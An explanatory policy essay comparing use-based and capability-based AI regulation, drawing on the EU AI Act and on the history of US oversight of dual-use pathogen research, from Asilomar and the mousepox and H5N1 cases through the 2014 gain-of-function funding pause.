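# Regulating AI by Capability or by Intended Use: Lessons from the Oversight of Dual-Use Research

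## What it means to regulate by use or by capability

Laws and official policies that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on people who build, sell or use AI systems. Legislators have relied mainly on two approaches to decide which systems those duties cover. Use-based regulation ties the duties to a system's intended purpose or setting, such as marking exams or selecting job applicants. A capability trigger imposes a review or some other duty when a system can do a specified thing, or when its makers expect that it will, whatever they built it for.

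The choice matters most for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because customers find thousands of uses for them that the developer never listed. Capability triggers are older than these models. The US government has applied them since 2012 to laboratory research on dangerous viruses and bacteria, where a project with a harmless purpose can produce a harmful organism. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses both approaches. It began as a set of risk tiers for intended uses, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models before adopting it.

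### One model, three uses

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it, and a software firm uses it to build a language tutor. The firm's legal position depends largely on what it writes about its product. The Act defines "intended purpose" (on the European Commission's *Article 3* page) as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance leaves language apps outside the Act's high-risk class if students choose them freely and earn no credential from them. It places a learning assistant inside that class if its end-of-unit reports help teachers set grades, even though the software could be identical in both cases.

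Another firm sells the same model as a tool that scores job applicants. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance treats ranking tools as high-risk even where recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A program that helps applicants tailor their own CVs and shows the result only to them is not high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, the seller of the scoring tool will have to meet them before putting the product on the market.

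Then a user asks the model for a plan to break into a hospital's network. No provider intended that use, so no product document describes it and no high-risk category covers it. The Act calls such conduct "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the term matters mainly to firms whose systems are high-risk for some other reason. Prosecutors can charge the attacker under criminal law, but usually only after the attack.

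The Act's capability trigger does cover this case. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Article 52* page says the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the test or the day it becomes known that it will. The developer may therefore owe duties while the model is still in training, before there is a tutor, a hiring tool or an attacker. But the trigger does little for a job applicant whom the scoring tool wrongly rejects, because sorting CVs takes no unusual ability and the harm comes from an employer using the tool in hiring.

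### Four questions for any trigger

Anyone who drafts a trigger has to decide which property counts, how to measure it, who determines whether a system has it, and whether the duty starts when the property is expected or when it is observed. The Act's two rules answer these questions differently.

| Question | Use-based rule: the hiring tool | Capability trigger: the model beneath it |
| --- | --- | --- |
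| Which property? | The purpose the provider intends | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models |
| How to measure it? | Read the instructions, advertising and technical documents | Benchmarks and other technical tools, with 10^25 training operations as a presumption |
| Who decides? | The provider first, then public authorities | The provider notifies and may contest the classification; the Commission can overrule it or designate a model itself |
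| When does the duty start? | On expectation, before sale | On either: when the model meets the test, or when it becomes known that it will |

The property in the right-hand column is relative, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The definition does not name any particular act, such as planning a cyberattack, that a model must be able to perform. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, favours a moving definition of this kind because it keeps exceptional rules on a small number of models. The property can also belong to the developer rather than the system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, published a proposal to apply a statute to large AI developers as companies, as American law already does with banks and insurers.

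Timing causes more trouble, because developers can predict how much computing power they will use to train a model more easily than what the model will be able to do. Training takes considerable planning, and developers allocate the computing resources up front, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs. But people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*.

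Duties that begin only when an event is observed have a different problem, because somebody has to recognise the event. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, which include deaths and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether an attack that shut down a hospital's network for a day would count. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software-package service, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

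A false positive occurs when a trigger catches a system that lacks the dangerous property, and a false negative when it misses a system that has it. All four choices affect how often each error occurs. A broadly worded property catches more harmless systems. A crude measurement produces errors of both kinds. A developer that judges its own model has a motive to find nothing. A duty that starts when a dangerous ability is expected will catch some models that never develop it, while one that starts when the ability is observed misses every dangerous model until somebody notices. The EU procedure partly remedies both errors. Developers can contest a classification, which helps correct false positives, and the Commission can designate models, which helps correct false negatives.

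### Capability and propensity

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition of capability, under which a system can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". Testers see only performance and have to infer capability from it. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw it out.

Propensity is how often a model does something unprompted in given conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts capability, what a system can do, with propensity, what it tends to do. A model able to plan a break-in might never attempt one unless a user asked, and a developer might train it to refuse even then, but its capability would still be high.

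Capabilities and propensities also need to be measured differently, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the standard model of test scores, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability always raises the chance of success. With a propensity, too much can do as much damage as too little. The paper therefore multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescales the product, so that success peaks between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. One of its test questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, and both a reckless system and a very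 cautious one will miss it.

Researchers tested six families of language models on four propensities, including risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. Scores from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. But the researchers had deliberately pushed the models in one direction or the other and kept the questions easy, so the results support the measuring scale more than they help a regulator predict how a model will behave when nobody is steering it. This difficulty is greater for deception, because its definition is disputed.

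### The dispute over emergence

For a regulator, an emergent capability is one that a model's developers did not specifically train for or predict, and that someone finds during or after training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower definition, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend in smaller models' performance. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose sharply only at about 10^23 operations.

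Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent jumps in ability to the way tests are scored. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, its chance of getting all five digits of an answer right is roughly p^5. As p rises from 50% to 90%, the score for complete answers rises from 3% to 59%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on a large public benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, and the jumps they re-examined disappeared when they gave partial credit.

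Later work has restored part of the original claim. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some abilities appear once a model's prediction error falls below a certain level, regardless of the metric. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models repeatedly from many random starting points. In one experiment, they reset and retrained part of a small language model 80 times. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions and others scored near zero, with few in between, and the split persisted under a continuous metric. They argue that the probability of a training run succeeding changes smoothly with model size. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that abilities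 appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, though earlier on average in larger models. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains part of many reported jumps, but that some jumps are real.

These experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, so they do not show how often a frontier developer will be surprised. They do suggest that forecasts from smaller models may be better at estimating the probability that a capability will appear than at predicting when. The metric argument also offers less reassurance than it first seems to, because an exploit either opens the network or fails, so regulators sometimes need the all-or-nothing score.

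### Proxy thresholds

Capabilities are hard to forecast and slow to test, so legislators often use a proxy threshold, a cutoff on an easily measured quantity that stands in for the capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured in practice. The usual quantity is training compute, the number of operations used in training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says compute is used mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

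Training compute has become a less reliable proxy for capability. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that developers can now add capability after training by letting a model reason for longer, sampling many answers, or connecting it to tools and memory. In Ansari's example, an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 in a system that makes up the difference when it is used. A threshold of 10^25 would miss that system. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes the same threat but notes that many of the techniques then available stopped helping beyond a certain point. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen and add further rules for models in use, which seems to be as much as the evidence supports.

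### The trade-off between misuse and use

A capability rule can also hinder good uses when it works as planned. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and argue that it affects nearly every attempt to stop bad uses. They distinguish measures that restrict a capability, those that limit the harm once misuse has occurred, and those that respond afterwards, for instance by punishment. Restrictions on capability tend to be the bluntest, because whoever imposes them knows least about what the user will do. For example, a question about the best ways to hack a particular network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff.

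Their test multiplies two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. The targetedness ratio is the share of that harm a measure removes divided by the share of that benefit it removes. (This follows the paper's formula; its verbal definition inverts the ratio.) The product is the harm averted per unit of benefit lost, so a measure is worth considering when the product exceeds 1.

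The paper mentions an OpenAI classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text. If a misuse filter had the same accuracy, and one request in 1,000 were malicious and did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good, the value ratio would be 0.1, the targetedness ratio about 2.9, and their product 0.29. The filter would destroy more than three times the value it protected. If each malicious request instead did 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good, the product would be 29 and the same poor filter would be well worth having.

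In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) asked why anyone would regulate AI by capability. Anderljung and Hazell accept that societies mostly punish crimes after the fact, but they point to exceptions such as the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and the controls on chemical ingredients. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, they say the case for restricting a capability is strongest when the harm is severe, later measures work poorly, and the restriction can spare legitimate users.

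Toxins come close to meeting all three conditions. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity. Running on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins within hours, some of them predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only through an online service that withholds the most toxic results, except from scientists approved to use them to develop countermeasures.

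### Pathogen research

Scientists who study pathogens, the viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease, faced this trade-off well before AI developers did. They grow a pathogen in cells or animals, alter it, and compare the altered strain with the original. They may edit chosen genes, or pass the pathogen from host to host so that the variants that grow best take over. Much of the work concerns transmissibility (how easily the pathogen spreads between hosts), virulence (how severe a disease it causes) and host range (which species it can infect). The same method can make a pathogen safer or more dangerous. In the 1930s Max Theiler and colleagues passed yellow fever virus through mouse and chicken tissue until it had lost most of its virulence, producing a vaccine that doctors still use. Passage through mammals can also adapt a bird flu virus to spread among them. A study that identifies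 the mutations responsible helps health agencies recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines, but an attacker can also learn from it which mutations to make. American policy calls legitimate work with this potential "dual-use research of concern". The scientist's purpose may be entirely good, so before anyone runs the experiment, reviewers have to judge what it could produce.

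## 1975 to 2014: from experiments of concern to the first binding rules

American biologists wrote their first rules for risky experiments because they feared accidents. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to suspend some work with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. Nobody knew whether a harmless gut bacterium might become dangerous once it carried foreign genes. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, based its 1976 guidelines on that principle.

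The guidelines were a condition of NIH grants, so an institution that took no NIH money could ignore them. Local committees, now called institutional biosafety committees, checked experiments. Officials reused both arrangements almost forty years later, when they wrote rules about misuse.

Misuse hardly came up at Asilomar, because the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The law regulated those weapons separately, according to purpose. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) summarises the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and the matching American statute. Both forbid biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful ends. A scientist whose experiment has a genuine peaceful purpose complies with both, however dangerous the result turns out to be.

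### Controls on who may hold a pathogen

Congress began by regulating who could obtain and possess dangerous pathogens. In the 1990s a researcher with ties to white supremacist groups tried to obtain plague bacteria from a commercial collection, and Congress responded with a 1996 law regulating transfers of 42 pathogens and toxins, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). After the September 11, 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress barred some people from possessing these "select agents" and required registration and background checks for those who worked with them.

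Controls of this kind work poorly for living things. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* points out that bacteria and viruses replicate, so a tiny seed stock can be grown into a large supply, and that most of them also occur in nature. The select agent rules also didn't cover what a scientist learned from a pathogen, so a laboratory that passed every background check and locked every freezer could still publish a method for anyone to read.

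### Mousepox

In early 2001, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra reported that they had unintentionally made a mouse virus more deadly. They had been trying to control Australia's periodic plagues of mice with a virus that would make the animals infertile. They chose mousepox, which infects mice but not people, as the carrier, and added a mouse gene that they hoped would strengthen the immune response. The altered virus instead suppressed part of the animals' defences. It killed mice of a strain that normally resists mousepox, and some vaccinated mice.

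Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, and readers of the paper immediately wondered whether the same change would let smallpox overcome the smallpox vaccine. The researchers had not been studying virulence. If an official had asked about the intended use of their work, they would have truthfully answered that it was pest control.

A rule based on expected results might not have done much better, because the team did not expect this one. Later in 2001 Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, two other Canberra researchers, argued in a commentary, *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted*, that earlier experiments had pointed to the outcome and a wider reading of the literature would have revealed it in advance. So the clearest example of an emergent danger in this field is also disputed. The dispute is a reason to have somebody other than the investigator review a proposal, though this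 helps only if the reviewer knows the relevant research.

### The Fink report and its seven experiments

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, assigned the problem to a committee led by Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The committee's 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually known as the Fink report. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the later federal policies to this report, particularly to its recommendation to review certain "experiments of concern".

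The committee named seven kinds of experiment and described each by what the experiment would do. The 2012 federal policy, discussed below, also has seven categories, but they differ slightly from the committee's.

| Fink report, 2004 | Federal policy, 2012 |
| --- | --- |
| Show how to make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or immunisation "without clinical or agricultural justification" |
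| Confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs | Confer resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments, or help the agent evade detection |
| Help an agent evade diagnosis or detection | (part of the category above) |
| Make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe virulent | Enhance the harmful consequences of the agent |
| Make a pathogen more transmissible | Increase stability, transmissibility or the ability to disseminate the agent |
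| Alter a pathogen's host range | Alter host range or tropism (which tissues the agent infects) |
| Enable the weaponisation of an agent or toxin | (no separate category) |
| (no separate category) | Make a host population more susceptible |
| (no separate category) | Generate or reconstitute an eradicated or extinct agent that is on the policy's list |

Purpose still mattered in one of the seven categories in the 2012 wording. An experiment that makes a vaccine ineffective is exempt from that category if it has a clinical or agricultural justification, which a team testing whether a vaccine still works against a new strain could often claim. The other six categories have no such exception, so an experiment that makes a virus more transmissible is covered however good the reason for it.

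The Fink committee wanted existing biosafety committees to review research, with a new national board to advise them. The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), in 2005. The NSABB could make recommendations but could not prohibit research. During its first seven years, the United States was still developing terms for describing dangerous research and had no general requirement to apply them.

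### Screening by journals

Journal editors had meanwhile started to review papers for potential harm. In early 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals jointly stated that editors should have a paper changed or reject it if they judged that its potential harm outweighed its benefit. The American Society for Microbiology, whose *Journal of Virology* had published the mousepox paper, screened submissions on dangerous agents, and its editors sent only a handful for further review.

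So low a number is hard to interpret. Perhaps few biologists write dangerous papers. But editors are mostly scientists without access to intelligence about who might misuse a result, and they receive a manuscript after the experiment is over, when the author has probably shown the findings to colleagues.

Such disputes tended to end in publication, as one did in 2005. *Analyzing a Bioterror Attack on the Food Supply*, by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford, used a mathematical model to examine what would happen if someone put botulinum toxin into the milk supply. The Department of Health and Human Services asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish it. The journal delayed the paper, listened to the officials, and then published it. The study did not involve growing or altering any organism, which would have mattered under the 2012 rules.

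### What "dual-use research of concern" means

The board's main early task was to define what reviewers should look for. Dual-use research is far too broad a class because "good science can be put to bad uses", as Bayha (2013) said in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a talk for NIH. The words "of concern" had to pick out a smaller group.

NSABB (2006) circulated a draft definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC), and the board adopted a lightly revised version in June 2007. The 2007 version defines DURC as research that, "based on current understanding, can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply. The misapplication must threaten public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment or materiel (equipment and supplies).

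"Based on current understanding" means the judgement rests on what scientists know at the time. If a committee clears a project in March and a discovery in June makes it look alarming, the committee was not wrong, but it may have to review the project again. The phrase also protects researchers from blame for missing a danger that the field had not yet recognised.

"Reasonably anticipated" is a test of foresight, so the investigator's intentions are irrelevant. The NSABB draft calls for sound judgement about "the probability or foreseeability" of misuse without putting a number on either. For research to meet the definition, reviewers must reasonably anticipate that it will yield a certain kind of knowledge, but they need only find that somebody *could* misapply that knowledge, not estimate whether anybody would. This suits biologists, who know much more about what experiments yield than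 about terrorists. The definition does not specify whose anticipation counts, and the mousepox experiment could fall inside or outside it depending on the answer.

The phrase "knowledge, products, or technologies" extends the definition to published papers as well as physical samples, filling a gap left by the select agent rules. It also makes the definition contentious, because restricting knowledge means restricting speech among scientists.

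The phrase "directly misapplied" narrows the definition most. Almost any finding about how a virus enters a cell might help a weapons maker after years of further work. The word "directly" is meant to exclude such findings and keep those an attacker could use more or less as they stand. NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), the official guide for review committees, gives practical questions for applying the word. Would misuse require significant further scientific advances? Would an attacker have to combine the result with other information, and is that information already available? How much skill and money would misuse take, and is the concern about the near or distant future?

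These are sensible questions, but the answers depend on the attacker. A method that a professional virologist can use directly may be useless to an amateur, and more people can use it as equipment gets cheaper. The government later tried to make the phrase more concrete. Texas Tech University's *Research Subject to Category 1 Oversight* reproduces the 2024 version, in which the test is whether someone could misapply the results "with no, or only minor, modification".

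The 2007 definition set no minimum severity, so on a literal reading a small threat to one farmer's crops would have qualified. In 2012 the government required a "significant threat with broad potential consequences", but also widened the definition slightly by adding threats to national security. NIH tells committees to worry most about information that somebody could use to harm large populations, cause public panic or force a costly response.

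In its draft, the NSABB recommended that "all life sciences research should be assessed for dual use potential", because any field might produce something dangerous. It also listed the creation of a "novel pathogenic agent" among the effects that deserved careful thought. The government's 2012 policy was narrower and included neither idea.

### The H5N1 dispute

The definition was still not binding when the board had to apply it to bird flu research in late 2011. H5N1 influenza had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another, and some virologists had doubted that it could ever spread through the air among mammals. Two teams with NIH funding had each made an altered H5N1 virus that spread this way between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and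 Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

The researchers were studying transmissibility, so the result was not a chance finding. They defended the work as an aid to surveillance of wild birds and poultry. Critics feared both deliberate misuse and an accidental escape from the laboratory.

In December 2011 the board advised the two journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It had never before recommended withholding part of a paper. The advice would work only if officials could get the details to scientists and health agencies who needed them, and American law provided no convenient way to do that. As the National Academies explain, a 1985 presidential directive says that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and that classification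 is the means of control where national security requires it, with no category in between. If the government held the details without classifying them, it might have to release them to anyone who filed a freedom of information request. If an agency decided that the missing passages should not leave the country, American scientists might need an export licence to discuss them with a foreigner, which would be a problem because influenza research is international. The Dutch government did require Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he could publish.

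The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012 and reversed itself. The teams had revised their papers, and Fouchier had made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Members concluded that the revised papers did not seem to contain information that would *immediately* enable misuse. They voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's in full. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, later complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

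The same people had applied the same definition to the same experiments and reached opposite conclusions within about three months. New facts and the discovery that the middle course did not work explain some of the change. But the board still split two to one in its second vote on Fouchier's paper, which suggests that experts can disagree considerably about how to apply the definition even when they have the finished results. A university committee reviewing a proposal has less information, because the experiments have not yet been done.

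In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had themselves promised to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the halt lasted until January 2013. That February, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the Department of Health and Human Services announced which H5N1 experiments it would fund. Among other conditions, the virus an experiment was expected to produce had to be one that could evolve naturally, and the research question had to matter for public health and have no safer way of being answered.

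In April 2012, according to the National Academies, the government removed from the board's charter the power to review particular experiments that raised new or especially complex problems. Congress considered going further, and the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* set out options that included federal review before publication, licences for researchers, and confining such work to the most secure laboratories. It warned that any of them might reduce the amount and quality of research. Congress enacted none of them, and the executive branch acted through funding rules.

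### The three-step test of 2012

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) came out on March 29, the first day of the board's second meeting on H5N1. It directed every federal agency that funds or conducts life sciences research to review its projects in three steps.

Reviewers first checked whether a project used any of 15 agents: eight viruses, six kinds of bacteria and one toxin. The list included Ebola, smallpox, anthrax, plague, highly pathogenic bird flu and two animal diseases, foot-and-mouth and rinderpest. If the project used one, they asked whether it "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" any of the seven effects in the right-hand column of the table above. They applied the definition of DURC only to projects that met both conditions, to decide whether the work was of concern.

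The wording of the middle step covers three kinds of effects: those the investigator plans ("aims to produce"), those a competent reviewer would foresee ("reasonably anticipated"), and those nobody foresaw ("produces"). A rule covering only planned effects would have missed the mousepox experiment, and adding foreseeable effects might not have been enough to include it.

A project found to be DURC could continue, but the agency had to weigh its risks and benefits and agree on a plan with the researchers. The plan could include changing the experiment, tightening security, checking that drugs or vaccines worked against the altered agent, or deciding in advance how to publish the results. If these measures were not enough, the agency could request voluntary cuts to a paper, classify the work, or withhold funding. The policy was binding only in a limited sense, because agencies could write conditions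 into new grants but had to ask institutions to cooperate when they could not amend existing ones.

The policy also required each agency to inventory its unclassified projects. Within 60 days, the agency had to tell the White House how many used a listed agent and how many of those also met the test of effects. Within 90 days, it had to report how many were DURC. In the first review of its own portfolio, NIH classified only a small number of the several hundred projects that used listed agents as DURC.

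Agencies also had to say how many DURC projects they had identified from the original proposal and how many from a later progress report, though the policy did not require anyone to publish this split. The split is interesting because it roughly measures how often a danger emerges after the work has begun.

### The institutional policy of 2014

Federal officials see a project only when researchers apply for money or submit a report, while the researchers' colleagues see it every week. For that reason, the government drafted a second policy in February 2013 that required universities and other laboratories to carry out the same test themselves. It issued the final version on September 24, 2014, to take effect a year later.

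Under this policy, the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, had to notify an institutional review entity (IRE) when starting work with a listed agent. The IRE, a committee of at least five people, checked that the agent was listed, reviewed the investigator's assessment of whether the work could produce any of the seven effects, and decided whether it was DURC. The institution had 30 days to report the decision to the funder. If the work was DURC, the institution had 90 days to submit a draft plan for managing the risk, and the funder had another 60 days to approve it. An experiment could be held up for about five months, because DURC was not to proceed without an approved plan.

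An institution that received any federal money for life sciences and worked with any of the 15 agents had to review all its work with them, including work that a company or charity had paid for. It had to certify compliance when it applied for funds and could lose funding if it broke the rules. A private laboratory with no federal money for life sciences had no such obligations, and the government could only encourage it to follow the rules.

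Commenters disagreed about the investigator's role. The draft required investigators only to report that they were using a listed agent. Nine of the 14 comments on this point supported having them assess the seven effects as well, and the final policy requires it. Four objected that the assessment was subjective and that investigators lacked the expertise. They had a point, and investigators' motives are also a problem. Gillum and colleagues cite research finding that principal investigators of high standing often resist safety requirements. The IRE made the final decision, but only about projects that someone had sent to it.

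Other commenters questioned whether the committees were able to do the job and whether different institutions would reach the same answers. In its guide, NIH acknowledges that committee members may be more used to judging the benefits of research than its risks, that assessing the risks "requires speculation", and that benefits and risks can rarely if ever be put on a common scale. NIH proposes a structured discussion among people of different backgrounds, which is probably the best available method but does not ensure that two universities will agree.

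### Why lists, and what they missed

The list of 15 agents works as a proxy threshold, much as training compute does in AI law. Officials can identify the organism from the first page of a grant application. Botulinum toxin counts in any quantity, so they don't need to know how much a project uses. A project must pass all three steps to count as DURC, so most biologists, whose work involves none of the listed agents, never have to consider the vaguer steps.

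NIH made this choice because these agents posed the greatest risk of deliberate misuse with mass casualties or devastating economic effects, and because review of this kind would be new to many institutions, so it seemed wise to start small and consider expanding later. The regulated institutions mostly liked the idea. The Office of Science and Technology Policy received 18 comments on whether to widen the scope. Eleven preferred the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven wanted it wider. Eight warned that expansion would harm research. More than half of the responses to the draft came from the institutions that would have to do the work, so the comments are better evidence of what those institutions wanted than of how burdensome wider rules would have been. One institution that already reviewed all its recombinant DNA work and all its work at the second-highest level of containment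 reported that a broader rule would add no burden.

The list's drawback was a set of false negatives, some of them deliberate. The policies did not cover weakened strains of the 15 agents, unless somebody restored their virulence. They also excluded computer modelling of the agents' biology, studies of the agents' effects on public health, and work that used only their genes. NIH gives "modeling the effects of a toxin" as an example of the public health studies. The 2005 milk paper would therefore have fallen outside the rules, although a federal department had thought it too dangerous to publish.

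The mousepox experiment, which did most to start the debate, would also have fallen outside the resulting rules at the first step. Mousepox is not one of the 15 agents, so the altered virus's effect on vaccinated mice would never have been considered. The result mattered because of what it suggested about smallpox, which is on the list, but that step covers only the organism used in the experiment.

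A list of named agents is also limited to dangers that people already know about. The reconstructed 1918 influenza virus was on the list because American scientists had rebuilt it in 2005. An organism that does not yet exist cannot be listed by name, and the government had dropped the board's category of novel agents, the only one that reached beyond known threats. The list also omitted SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that had already killed people. The policies encouraged institutions to consider other agents voluntarily, but doing so created no federal duty.

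One respondent to the 2013 draft proposed dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that might produce one of the seven effects. The Office of Science and Technology Policy recorded the suggestion but kept the list. In July 2026, the federal government adopted a policy similar to the proposal. The proposal would have covered the mousepox experiment once its result was known, and perhaps before. But every biologist in the country would also have had to judge whether an experiment might, for instance, alter a microbe's host range, which a great deal of harmless work does.

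The day after the final policy appeared, Akst pointed out in *Dangerous Research Regs Released* that it also made no specific mention of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, even though the H5N1 experiments had prompted much of the debate. The policy would still have sent both ferret studies to a committee, because bird flu was on the list and two of the seven effects, greater transmissibility and altered host range, describe what the studies achieved. But it did not settle whether the government should pay for such experiments at all, the question that had divided the board. Within a month, and almost a year before the institutional policy took effect, the White House stopped new funding for some of them.

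## 2014 to 2017: the pause on gain-of-function funding

The White House paused the funding after three safety lapses at federal laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014, though nobody fell ill. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, announced that one of its laboratories had failed to kill anthrax bacteria before sending them to less secure laboratories, possibly exposing dozens of staff. In July government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. The CDC then disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of milder bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture.

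None of these accidents involved gain-of-function studies as such, according to NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). But they happened at agencies that set safety standards for other laboratories, which made it harder to argue that good containment was enough protection.

### The Cambridge Working Group and Scientists for Science

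In July 2014 a group of scientists calling itself the Cambridge Working Group published a statement about experiments that create new pathogens able to cause a pandemic. The group pointed out that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening in American laboratories more than twice a week on average. One worker infected with a newly made, highly transmissible virus could start an outbreak that nobody could contain. New influenza strains have infected a quarter or more of the world's people within two years. The group asked for such experiments to be curtailed until someone had assessed their risks and benefits quantitatively and credibly, and had compared the experiments with safer methods.

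Another group, Scientists for Science, replied later that month that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely and that medicine depended on the work. Its members argued that the benefits of research are often unexpected and build up over years, so comparing risks and benefits in advance would be unreliable. They wanted governments to rely on secure buildings, trained staff and existing regulation, and not to restrict which experiments scientists chose.

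Better containment makes accidents rarer, but the Cambridge group's case rested on how bad the worst accident could be. A one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that killed 50 million people would still mean 50 expected deaths. The argument from unexpected benefits also applies to unexpected dangers, such as the mousepox team's most important result. Scientists for Science had a strong point about measurement, though. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 studies, told NPR (2014) that a quantitative analysis would be "close to impossible" and that the decision would remain somebody's judgement call.

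### The terms of the pause

On October 17 the White House largely took the Cambridge group's side. It withheld new funding from projects that "may be reasonably anticipated to confer attributes to influenza, MERS, or SARS viruses" if the altered virus would have "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route" (U.S. Government, 2014). Pathogenicity is the ability to cause disease. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and a founder of the Cambridge group, called the decision "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

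Like the 2012 policy, the notice covered experiments based on what they could be expected to produce, but this was easy to misread. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes the pause as applying to projects in which strengthening the virus was "the intent of the research". On that reading, a scientist who expected to produce a more dangerous virus but had a different aim could have continued the work.

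Officials chose the three viruses because all of them can make people seriously ill and spread through the respiratory tract. In answers issued that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that the pause covered any influenza virus, including seasonal strains. It did not cover work on isolated genes, computer modelling, most surveillance, or tests of natural viruses unless the tests were expected to strengthen them. The head of a funding agency could grant a written exception for research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

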